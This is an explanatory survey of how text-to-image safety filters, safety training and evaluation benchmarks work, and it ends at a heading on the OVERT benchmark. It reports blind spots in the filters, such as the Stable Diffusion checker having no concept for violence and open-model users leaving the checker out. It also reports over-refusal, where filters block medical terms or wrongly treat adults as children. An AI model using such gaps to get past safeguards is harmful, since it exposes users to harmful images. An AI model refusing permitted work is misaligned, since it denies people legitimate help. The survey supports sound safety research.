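# Safety filters, safety training and user-specific policies in text-to-image models

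## How image generators work and where safety rules can act

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most of the openly released models that researchers study, including the Stable Diffusion family that appeared in 2022, are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Their developers trained them on enormous collections of captioned images from the web. Those collections include pornography, gore and hateful symbols, and the models can reproduce all of these, sometimes when users haven't asked for them.

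Developers limit unwanted content in two main ways. They put filters around the model to block prompts or finished images, or they use in-model alignment, which alters the model's weights or generation process to make such content less likely. Both usually apply a uniform policy, one set of rules about acceptable images for every user. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that no single setting suits both a medical educator who needs accurate anatomy and a parent who wants to shield a child.

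### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user types "a bear watching a bird in a forest". A network called a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, or list of numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP also has an image encoder, and its training pushed the vectors of matching captions and images close together. The cosine of the angle between a text vector and an image vector therefore measures how well the text fits the image. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Researchers also use CLIP to build harm detectors and quality scores.

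The picture does not begin as pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. This saves a great deal of computation. They then trained a second network to undo noise. For each training image they added a random amount of noise to the latent and penalised the network for its error in predicting that noise:

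$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $\mathcal{E}(x)$ its latent, $y$ its caption and $\tau_\theta(y)$ the encoded caption. The added noise $\epsilon$ is drawn at random from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. The timestep $t$ sets the amount of noise, $z_t$ is the resulting noisy latent, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise, with $\theta$ for its weights. The double bars with the small 2s give the squared size of the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over images, captions, noise and timesteps. The loss has no term for whether an image is harmful.

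To generate an image, Stable Diffusion starts with a latent of pure random noise, denoises it repeatedly and passes the clean latent to the decoder, which produces the image (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023). This commonly takes about 50 denoising steps. The early steps mostly determine the composition, and the later ones fill in detail.

The words reach the picture through cross-attention, an operation inside the denoising network:

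$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the current latent, one for each position in the grid. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt, one of each per token. Learned matrices produce all three. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well every position matches every token, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives a mix of the token values in those proportions. Plotting the weights for a single word gives a rough map of where that word acts; *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows such maps for "bear" and "bird". Safety researchers also use attention maps. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in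 Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find the part of an image where an unwanted concept persists.

The prompt's pull is often too weak on its own, and nearly all systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they deleted the condition at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At generation time the system makes both predictions and extrapolates from one through the other:

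$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The result $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise estimate the system uses, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale (the timestep is omitted). With $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, with $s=1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's influence. If the network predicts 0.2 at one point of the grid without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 yields 0.95. Ho and Salimans, who write the same rule with $w=s-1$, found that stronger guidance makes the images less diverse. The bracketed difference is a direction towards whatever the prompt describes. A safety method can compute the same kind of direction for "nudity" or "violence" and subtract it.

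### Where a rule can intervene

Safety rules can act first on the training data. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) report in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that Stable Diffusion's first versions learned from 2.32 billion English image-text pairs, taken from a collection whose creators had labelled potentially inappropriate items but left them in. To test the effect, the researchers generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using the country's adjective followed by "body" as the prompt. On average, 35% of the images were explicit nudes, and for Japan over 75% were. For version 2.0, the developers removed sexual material from the diffusion model's training data but not from the text encoder's, which reduced the skew but did not eliminate it. Schramowski and colleagues nevertheless advise against removing all such material, because a model that has learned about a concept can use that knowledge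 to avoid it.

Once a model exists, its operator can block a prompt or have a language model rewrite it. During denoising, software can change the noise estimate or the attention weights. Further training or direct editing can permanently change the network's weights. A classifier can also inspect the finished image. Stable Diffusion, for example, comes with a safety checker that withholds images it flags. With an open model, whoever runs the software can leave out the checker. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica, a public site for searching and generating images, produced images that the checker would have withheld. Changes to the weights are saved in the model file, so they remain when someone else runs the model.

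Some current commercial generators are multimodal models rather than plain diffusion models. In OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, released in March 2025, one model handles the conversation and produces the picture. Such a model can decline a request in words before drawing anything, and a developer can give it a written policy as an instruction. A request may also build up over several messages and uploaded photographs, so a filter that checks only the latest message can miss part of it. If a model produces an image as a sequence of tokens, it has no noise estimate to edit, so methods that depend on the guidance formula can't be applied directly. Filters on text and finished images still work. Because companies keep these models' weights private, most public evidence about in-model alignment comes from open diffusion models, very often Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which are now several generations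 old.

### Two separate questions

Safety controls for image generators differ in two main design choices. The control can sit outside the image model or inside it, and the policy can be uniform or conditional. A conditional policy is supplied when the system runs and can differ by user, product or place.

A safety control can easily be both learned from examples and static, meaning that its policy can't vary after it is built. A filter that relies on an image classifier has learned from examples just as a diffusion model has, and most safety training produces a fixed policy. SafetyDPO, for example, fine-tunes a diffusion model on pairs of images and treats the safe image as the better one for everybody, so a developer would have to train the model again to change the policy. It is easy to confuse being learned with being adaptable. Lei and colleagues describe their own work as a move "from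 static filtration to user-conditioned adaptation", which suggests that filters are fixed and that trained models adapt.

| | Uniform policy | Conditional policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the model | Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which applies one rule to every finished image | A language model that rewrites each prompt to fit the user's profile, which Lei and colleagues test as a baseline |
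| Inside the model | SafetyDPO, which trains one ranking of safe over unsafe images into the weights | Lei and colleagues' adapter, which feeds a user profile into cross-attention |

Some methods fit more than one category. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the denoising away from a written list of concepts, at one of four preset strengths, and Schramowski and colleagues remark that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different settings. The same mathematics produces a uniform policy if the operator picks one preset for everybody, or a conditional policy if each user picks their own. Some detectors monitor the denoising process but use what they find only to block, as a filter would.

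Whatever the policy, a control's position in the system affects which problems it can detect and how easily it can be reused. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) compared detectors across five generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the much newer Z-Image. A text classifier's detection rates were identical on the old model and the new because its only input is the prompt. An operator can therefore move such a filter between models without retraining it, but the filter cannot detect problems specific to one model, such as producing nudes in response to the name of a country.

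### How researchers count harm

To compare safeguards, researchers need prompts that tend to produce harmful images and a way to judge thousands of results. The most widely used prompt set is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues published with Safe Latent Diffusion. They searched Lexica for 26 keywords and phrases, kept up to 250 prompts for each and removed duplicates. That left 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Real users wrote these prompts, and few look alarming. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of them toxic.

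Researchers mostly use two detectors to judge images. NudeNet, which the developer notAI-tech distributes, locates body parts and gives each one of 18 labels, such as "belly exposed" or "buttocks covered", with a confidence score. Researchers decide which labels count as nudity and how confident the detector must be, so two papers that report NudeNet results may be measuring different things. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, also counted exposed breasts and buttocks, including male breasts. Shi and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.6, while Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, set it at 0.8.

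Q16 covers a broader range of content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it from CLIP and a database of 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people had rated for morality. They learned two text vectors, one for the badly rated photographs and one for the well rated, and Q16 assigns a new image to whichever is closer by cosine similarity. It reached 96% accuracy on that database. On ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, it flagged about 40,500 of 1.33 million images, with gas masks, guillotines and revolvers at the top of the list and many ticks and spiders further down. This was tolerable for Q16's original purpose, which was to help people document datasets, with a human checking what it flagged. Schramowski and colleagues advised against deleting images based on its output alone.

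Inappropriate probability (IP) is the share of generated images that at least one of the two detectors, Q16 and NudeNet, flags as unsafe. With ten images per I2P prompt, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an overall IP of 0.39. By category, IP ranged from 0.34 for harassment and illegal activity to 0.52 for shocking images.

Both false alarms and misses distort that number. Schramowski and colleagues estimate false alarms at 6% to 14% of images, depending on the category, so a model that produced nothing objectionable would still not score zero. Misses may be the larger problem. When Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on nudity, NudeNet was almost always right about the images it flagged, but it found only 57% of the nude images from Stable Diffusion and about half of the nude images in two sets of real images. Q16 found fewer than 6% of the generated nude images. An IP value is therefore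 a poor estimate of how many harmful images a model makes.

Comparing methods on the same prompts with the same detector should be more reliable, and is usually what a paper needs, but the results can still reverse under a different evaluator. Kil and colleagues tested the strongest preset of Safe Latent Diffusion on 60 self-harm prompts from I2P. The Q16 detector flagged 13% of its images, the lowest rate of any method they tried, against 82% for the unmodified model. They then used a vision-language model, which takes in an image together with written instructions, to classify images as full violations, partial violations, safe, or not relevant to the subject. It classified only 5% of the same method's images as safe or partial violations, against 43% for the unmodified model. Such reversals happen partly because strong steering can reduce an image to noise, which a detector doesn't flag.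 The vision-language model has faults too, since a majority of human annotators agreed with it on only 32 of the 85 images it labelled full violations. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that a disagreement between evaluators doesn't show which one is right about a given image.

Another weakness is that the detectors' categories are fixed. NudeNet has only 18 body-part labels, and *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes Q16 as a comparison with a fixed set of stored vectors. Neither has a category for propaganda, as Lei and colleagues point out, and neither can apply a rule that a user has just written. A detector with one built-in definition of harm therefore cannot show whether a system has followed a conditional policy that defines harm differently. Lei and colleagues added a vision-language classifier for that reason.

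Detectors are also less useful for evaluating a method that already uses them. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) acknowledges that using NudeNet for both steering and scoring is circular, and adds two other evaluators. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses NudeNet and an OpenAI moderation service in training, and reserves Q16 as an independent check.

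A model that drew only grey squares would have an excellent safety record, so papers also report how faithfully images follow their prompts. The usual measure is the CLIP score, which *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed for judging captions. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v})=2.5\times\max(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),0)$$

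where $\mathbf{c}$ is CLIP's vector for the text and $\mathbf{v}$ its vector for the image. Image-generation papers commonly report the cosine times 100 instead, which is why Lei and colleagues can list 33.40 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. They computed it, as is customary, on everyday captions, where a high score is plainly good. On a prompt that requests something forbidden, a successful safeguard should lower the score, and so should a ruined image. Nor can the score show whether the forbidden content has gone. Liu and colleagues compared images from prompts with and without a nudity term, scored each against both versions of the text, and found that the distributions overlapped heavily.

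## Blocklists, prompt classifiers and image classifiers

A filter checks a prompt, an uploaded photograph or a finished image, then allows or blocks the request. Developers can add a filter without retraining the model, and can replace it if it performs badly. Filters differ mainly in how much context they use, from single words to an entire image together with its prompt.

### Word lists

A blocklist is a list of words that a prompt may not contain. The software converts the prompt to lower case, splits it into words and looks each one up. If any word is on the list, the service returns an error message and the image model never runs. The check takes almost no computation, and the operator can see exactly which word caused a refusal.

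Blocklists are weak because they match spelling rather than meaning. A list that contains "naked" but not "nude" misses prompts that use "nude". Operators can add synonyms, plurals and misspellings, but many prompts that lead to harmful images, including most of those in I2P, contain no alarming words. Each additional language needs its own entries, which can match harmless words in other languages. For example, blocking "Gift", the German word for poison, can also block the English word "gift". Searching inside longer words catches more variants, but it also blocks "Sussex" if the list contains "sex".

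A longer blocklist also catches more words with innocent uses. In early 2023, the commercial image generator Midjourney refused prompts containing "placenta", "cervix", "urethra" or "mammary glands", according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The ban was a temporary measure against shocking and gory images. Some users who tried these words lost access for a limited time.

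Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, ran into the ban when she asked Midjourney for a fun picture of a placenta as a gift for a friend, a cell biologist who studies the organ (The Intercept, 2023). She then found other banned words and sent them to MIT Technology Review. Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 also blocked prompts about abortion from journalists at The Intercept. Midjourney's error message identified "abortion" as the banned word, while DALL-E 2's referred only to a content policy.

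Midjourney wanted to stop gore and pornography, but a word list blocks every use of a word. Blocking anatomical terms burdens people like Rockwell and her friend, who use them at work.

### Classifying the prompt

A prompt classifier tries to take meaning into account. One common design reuses vectors from a text encoder such as CLIP's. The operator writes a list of unwanted concepts, the encoder turns each concept into a vector, and the filter measures how close the prompt's vector comes to any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, treat this as the standard form of a safety filter. It blocks a prompt $p$ when

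$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\cos\bigl(f(p),f(c)\bigr)>\tau$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the list of concepts, $f$ is the text encoder and $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets. Since "nude" and "naked" have similar vectors, one entry covers both, along with many phrases that nobody thought to list.

Plain similarity is still an imprecise measure. A single vector has to represent the entire prompt, so one alarming phrase in a long and otherwise ordinary description may barely change it. And because CLIP learned from captioned pictures, a surgeon's prompt and a horror fan's prompt can have similar vectors if the pictures they describe would look alike.

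*Latent Guard* (2024), by Runtao Liu, Ashkan Khakzar and colleagues, addresses the long-prompt problem by adding a small trained network on top of the text encoder. For each concept on the list, an attention step weights the prompt's tokens by their relevance to that concept and combines them into one vector. If a long description of a busy street mentions a stabbing, the combined vector for "murder" should draw mainly on the tokens about the stabbing. The filter compares each combined vector with the concept's own vector and blocks the prompt if any pair is close enough.

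To train Latent Guard, the researchers had a language model write prompts about several hundred harmful concepts, and harmless versions of the same scenes. Training moved the embedding of each harmful prompt closer to that of its own concept and further from those of the other concepts. When synonyms replaced the listed words in their tests, a word list did little better than guessing, while Latent Guard classified about four in five prompts correctly.

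An operator can add concepts to Latent Guard's blocklist or remove them without retraining the model, so the policy can vary between products. However, this control is coarse. A hospital could remove "blood" from the list, but it could not use the list to allow blood in an operating theatre and forbid it in a street fight.

Zhang and colleagues compare a prompt with groups of examples instead of single concepts. They train a small network to transform CLIP's text vectors so that harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart, and store the results for many labelled prompts. They then classify a new prompt by its nearest neighbours in both groups. A prompt fairly close to "violence" can therefore pass if it is closer still to a cluster of harmless film descriptions. A single fixed threshold would treat it the same as every other prompt with the same violence score.

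A language model can classify prompts using more context, because it reads the whole prompt along with a written list of rules. Meta's Llama Guard models, for example, receive instructions that list the hazard categories, and they output "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the category code. Word order and setting affect the result, so such a classifier has a better chance of distinguishing a breast examination from a pornographic scene. However, every request requires an extra model call, which adds delay and expense.

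None of these classifiers sees the picture, so they all miss harmful content that the image model adds to an innocent prompt.

### Rewriting the prompt

With DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in October 2023, ChatGPT rewrote each user's request before passing it to the image model, so a request could be changed instead of refused. According to OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3, the rewriting made prompts more detailed and enforced policy. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, gave people specific attributes and described branded objects in generic terms. A request for a famous singer holding a well-known cola might reach the image model as "a woman with long dark hair on a stage, holding a plain red can".

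Rewriting a prompt can avoid a refusal when only a detail of the request is a problem, but it can also change the request in ways the user didn't ask for and may not notice. Developers who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API could check for changes because the API returned the revised prompt with the image.

With prompt rewriting, as with any other text filter, a clean prompt can still lead to an unacceptable image. OpenAI therefore also kept blocklists, prompt classifiers and image classifiers for DALL-E 3. The rewriting rules are text, so an operator can easily change them or vary them by user, as in the baseline that Lei and colleagues tested.

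### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Image classifiers inspect the finished picture. The best-documented one is the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, since anyone can read its code in Diffusers, an open-source library that the company Hugging Face maintains. CLIP's image encoder first turns the picture into a vector of 768 numbers. The checker then computes the cosine similarity between that vector and 17 stored concept vectors, each of which has its own threshold. For concept $i$ the score is

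$$s_i=\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{c}_i)-\tau_i+a$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the image's vector, $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the stored concept vector, $\tau_i$ is its threshold, and $a$ is an adjustment that is normally zero. If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the library replaces the image with a black one and prints a warning that suggests trying another prompt or random starting point.

The adjustment comes from three more vectors, which the code calls "special care" concepts. The checker compares the image with these first. A match sets $a$ to 0.01, which makes the checker slightly stricter about the other 17 concepts, but it doesn't block the image by itself.

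Suppose that CLIP's vectors had two numbers instead of 768, and that an image has the vector (1, 5) and a stored concept has the vector (1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 1. The vectors have lengths of √26 (about 5.10) and 1, so the cosine is 1 ÷ (5.10 × 1), or about 0.196. Subtracting a threshold of 0.200 gives a score of −0.004, and the image passes as long as the other concepts also score zero or less. Suppose next that the same image has a cosine of 0.230 with a special-care vector, which is above that vector's threshold of 0.220. This raises the adjustment to 0.01 and the concept's score to 0.006, so the user gets a black picture.

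The real thresholds also lie near 0.2. The measure can reach 1, but everyday captions and the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes from them average only about 0.33. Useful thresholds therefore lie in a narrow band, and a shift of 0.01 can change whether a borderline image is blocked. According to a comment in the code, raising the adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless images. Changing the adjustment requires editing the software.

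Changing what the checker looks for is harder because its developers published the concept vectors without the words behind them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out likely words by comparing the vectors with those of ordinary vocabulary. The 17 concepts were all sexual, and the special-care concepts referred to children. The checker has no concept for violence or gore, so a violent image passes unless it resembles something sexual.

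Replacing a flagged image with a black picture also discards the whole image, even if the problem is confined to one corner or the checker is wrong. Zhang and colleagues propose finding the part of the image that most resembles the harmful concept and editing only that part.

### Classifiers that combine vision and language

Newer image classifiers are vision-language models. Researchers built LlavaGuard by training one on images with safety labels. It takes in an image and a written policy with nine categories, and returns a rating, the relevant category and a short explanation. Google's ShieldGemma 2, released in 2025, has four billion parameters and takes in an image and one policy at a time. Google trained it for three policies: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. It returns the probability that the image breaks the policy, and the operator sets the threshold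 for blocking.

Both models accept a policy as text, but in ordinary use they are closer to fixed classifiers than that suggests. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) classes LlavaGuard's nine categories as fixed. An operator can exempt a category or adjust the rules within it, but can't add a new one.

UnsafeBench, which Yiting Qu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a test set for comparing such classifiers. It contains about 10,000 web and AI-generated images, which people labelled as safe or unsafe. The table below shows scores that Piao and colleagues bring together for nine of its categories, with 100 as the best possible score. MultiHeaded is a set of small classifiers that share CLIP's image encoder. QwenGuard is the version of LlavaGuard that uses a Qwen model, and GLM-4V-9B is a general-purpose vision-language model not trained as a safety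 filter. A dash means no score.

| Category | Stable Diffusion checker | MultiHeaded | QwenGuard | ShieldGemma 2 | GLM-4V-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual | 78.5 | 75.7 | 51.2 | 72.9 | 81.9 |
| Shocking | – | 74.9 | 74.2 | 43.9 | 66.7 |
| Violence | – | 42.6 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| Self-harm | – | – | 59.6 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Hate | – | 29.2 | 26.3 | 24.1 | 24.9 |
| Illegal activity | – | – | 25.2 | 53.2 | 67.7 |
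| Deception | – | – | 23.0 | 45.2 | 48.1 |
| Political | – | 60.0 | 12.2 | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| Spam | – | – | 3.7 | 48.4 | 53.5 |

The simple Stable Diffusion checker did better on sexual content than both specialised vision-language models. The main advantage of newer filters is that they cover more kinds of harm, but they perform poorly on those additional kinds. None of the five filters reached 30 on hate, possibly because hateful pictures often depend on a symbol or slogan that means little without its context.

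The general-purpose model beat QwenGuard in six of the nine categories and ShieldGemma 2 in all nine, probably partly because of mismatched definitions. QwenGuard was trained on LlavaGuard's policy, but UnsafeBench's labels follow a different one, so a low score can mean that the classifier defines unsafe content differently. This explains QwenGuard's 3.7 on spam more easily than a failure to recognize what is in the picture. Most of the categories also fall outside the three policies that Google trained ShieldGemma 2 to apply. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Piao and colleagues took some of the scores from earlier publications.

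### Harm in an image's text or use

UnsafeBench's categories mostly concern what a picture shows. Current generators can also produce readable text, diagrams and convincing documents, which can do harm without showing anything shocking. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this functional visual harm in *FVH-Bench*. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster for children that gives unsafe advice about medication. They distinguish images that help someone carry out a harmful act, fabricate evidence, imitate an app or website, use an institution's authority, or present harmful content persuasively.

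The benchmark has 669 prompts. Language-model agents drafted them, and at least four of five human reviewers had to approve each one. Eleven generators from OpenAI, Google, xAI, ByteDance and the Wan team refused an average of 2.45% of the requests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%, but three AI judges also gave it the highest average score, 4.93 out of 5, for how fully its images carried out the harmful request. The judges' averaged scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 300 images.

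More capable generators produced more harmful images by this measure. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between following the prompt and realising the harm was 0.96. This is partly expected, because an image that closely follows a harmful prompt will almost by definition contain more of the harm. Still, it means that generators' errors used to provide some protection, which disappears as text and layout improve.

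Zhu and colleagues then ran existing detectors on 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same kinds.

| Detector | Input | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Image | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Image | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image | 14.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompt and image | 43.0% | 0% |
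| Shieldstral | Image | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | Image | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | Image | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at practically the same rate, so its verdicts did not help tell them apart on this material. Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful images when it was given the prompt as well as the image. A fake bank statement looks like a real one, and often only the prompt reveals the intent to deceive, so a filter that receives only the image lacks that evidence.

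The last row shows Zhu and colleagues' method. For each of the five harmful functions, the model checks separately whether the image has the relevant content, whether the harm would be substantial and whether the visual form supports it. It also looks for context that makes the image harmless, such as a warning. Asking separate questions raised GPT-5.4's detection rate by 28 percentage points and took an average of 1.57 model calls per image instead of one.

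That gain may not carry over fully to other material, since the questions follow the same five functions that produced the test images. The test found no false alarms, but it included only 200 harmless images, and a true rate of about 1.5% could still produce none. The prompts don't reflect how often real users make such requests. The researchers measured how useful an image appears for a harmful purpose, but didn't test whether it would deceive or injure anyone.

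### Filtering the training data

A developer can also run a classifier over the training images and discard those it flags, so that the model learns from less unwanted material. Google DeepMind describes "extensive filtering and data labeling" for Nano Banana 2, an image model from 2026. OpenAI and the video company Runway also filter their training data.

Mistakes in filtering the training data affect everything the model later draws. OpenAI reported in *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) that removing sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's data made captions containing "woman" 14% rarer and captions containing "man" only 6% rarer. The classifier had discarded more pictures of women, and OpenAI had to give the remaining ones extra weight in training to compensate. Data filtering is also the hardest kind of filtering to adjust. If a model has seen hardly any anatomical images, no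 later setting can make it draw anatomy well for a medical school.

### How commercial services combine filters

Commercial services apply several checks in sequence because no single check covers everything. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a language model first checks each request against OpenAI's policy and refuses it if necessary. In April, OpenAI had said that "safety classifiers" did this for the previous version. If the request passes, a second model, trained by OpenAI to reason about the prompt's intent and OpenAI's content policies, examines all the text and images going into the generator. It considers uploaded photographs and instructions together because an innocent photograph and an innocent-sounding edit can produce a forbidden image when combined. The same model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

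OpenAI tested the complete system with prompts that its staff had designed to produce forbidden images. Each prompt ended in a safe image, a block, or an unsafe image that would have reached the user. These are the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
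| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The filters' contribution varies greatly between categories. Few sexual prompts produced a safe image, and the filters blocked over 99% of the rest. Most wrongdoing prompts produced safe images, but the filters blocked only about 78% of those that didn't. Wrongdoing is also the category closest to the functional harms in FVH-Bench, which come from what someone can do with the image.

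Some of these percentages are based on little data. The 0% for extremism may come from as few as 39 prompts, the smallest number that fits the published figures. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors. No difference from the previous version in the rate of unsafe images shown was statistically significant. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in everyday use should be lower.

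OpenAI's figures look far better than those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that GPT Image 2 refused only about one harmful request in twenty. The two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI scores violations of its own policy, while FVH-Bench scores how well an image would serve a harmful purpose. A service can do well on OpenAI's measure and badly on FVH-Bench if its policy barely covers forged records and misleading posters, or if its classifiers rarely detect them.

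Even very low error rates affect many images at the scale of these services. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. A filter that wrongly blocked one in a thousand would stop about 4 million images a week.

Google publishes less about its filters. Google DeepMind's June model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), lists dataset filtering, several kinds of safety training and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". The policy covers child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The card gives detailed scores for image quality but no failure rates for the safeguards, so outsiders can't compare them with OpenAI's.

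Video adds more material to check. For Sora 2, its video generator, OpenAI runs safety models on the prompt, output frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. These checks work if the user waits for a finished clip. With live generation, the user sees each frame as the model makes it, before any final check can take place.

*Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a moderation system that Runway has designed for that situation. The system first runs a fast check on the user's input. Once the video is streaming, it sends frames to CoPE-B, a classifier from the company Zentropi, and stops the stream if CoPE-B finds a violation. CoPE-B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one input, which keeps it quick. It takes less than half a second on average to reach a verdict.

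The design accepts the risk of briefly showing prohibited material so that users can see the video immediately. In Runway's tests, the input check stopped the worst content, but borderline requests sometimes led to brief views of prohibited material, such as female nipples, before the stream ended. McDowell gives no figures for how often this happened. The system checks the complete video again before the user can download or share it, because frames that are harmless individually can break the rules when combined.

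Runway handles child sexual abuse material separately. It compares everything users upload with databases of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and runs a dedicated classifier to find images that aren't in any database. Hash matching is very reliable for known files, but a newly generated picture has no entry in any database, so a service has to rely on classifiers to check outputs.

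## How often fixed filters are wrong

A filter makes a false positive when it blocks something the policy allows, and a false negative when it lets through something the policy forbids. Researchers call a wrongly blocked request an over-refusal. The false-positive rate is the share of allowed requests that a filter blocks, and recall is the share of forbidden requests it catches.

Making a filter stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and which error is worse depends on the content. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a classifier used to detect children in uploaded pictures, because at launch the company did not allow users to edit realistic pictures of children. OpenAI tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. In a test, it correctly labelled 97% of realistic images of children but only 78% of realistic images of adults, so some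 young-looking adults could not edit their own photographs.

### Why most blocks can be mistaken

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1% are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

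The filter is right about 95% of all requests, yet 49,500 of its 59,000 blocks, or 84%, are mistakes. Harmless requests are so much more common that a small percentage of them outnumbers nearly all of the harmful ones. If $p$ is the harmful share of requests, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{mistaken share of blocks}=\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+rp}$$

Better recall hardly changes the result. A filter that caught every harmful request but blocked 5% of the harmless ones would be wrong in 83% of its blocks. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would lower that to 34%. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, the original filter would be wrong in 98% of its blocks.

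Real false-positive rates depend heavily on which harmless requests a researcher tests. They can be very low on ordinary requests. *AtelierEval* (2026) compares how well people and language models write prompts for tasks designed by experts. Only one image generator in the study, Flux-Pro, refused any prompts, and it refused 5 of 7,200. OpenAI reported that its GPT-4o image generator had an over-refusal rate of 0.7% on prompts meant to resemble real use, but 14.4% on prompts from outside testers who were trying to get past the safeguards. If 0.7% of the harmless requests in the example above were blocked, 42% of all blocks would still be mistakes.

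In OpenAI's figures for the outside testers' prompts, the prompt and image filters alone gave 4.5% unsafe results and 5.9% over-refusal. When the chat model could also refuse requests, unsafe results fell to 2.9% but over-refusal rose to 14.4%.

### The OVERT benchmark

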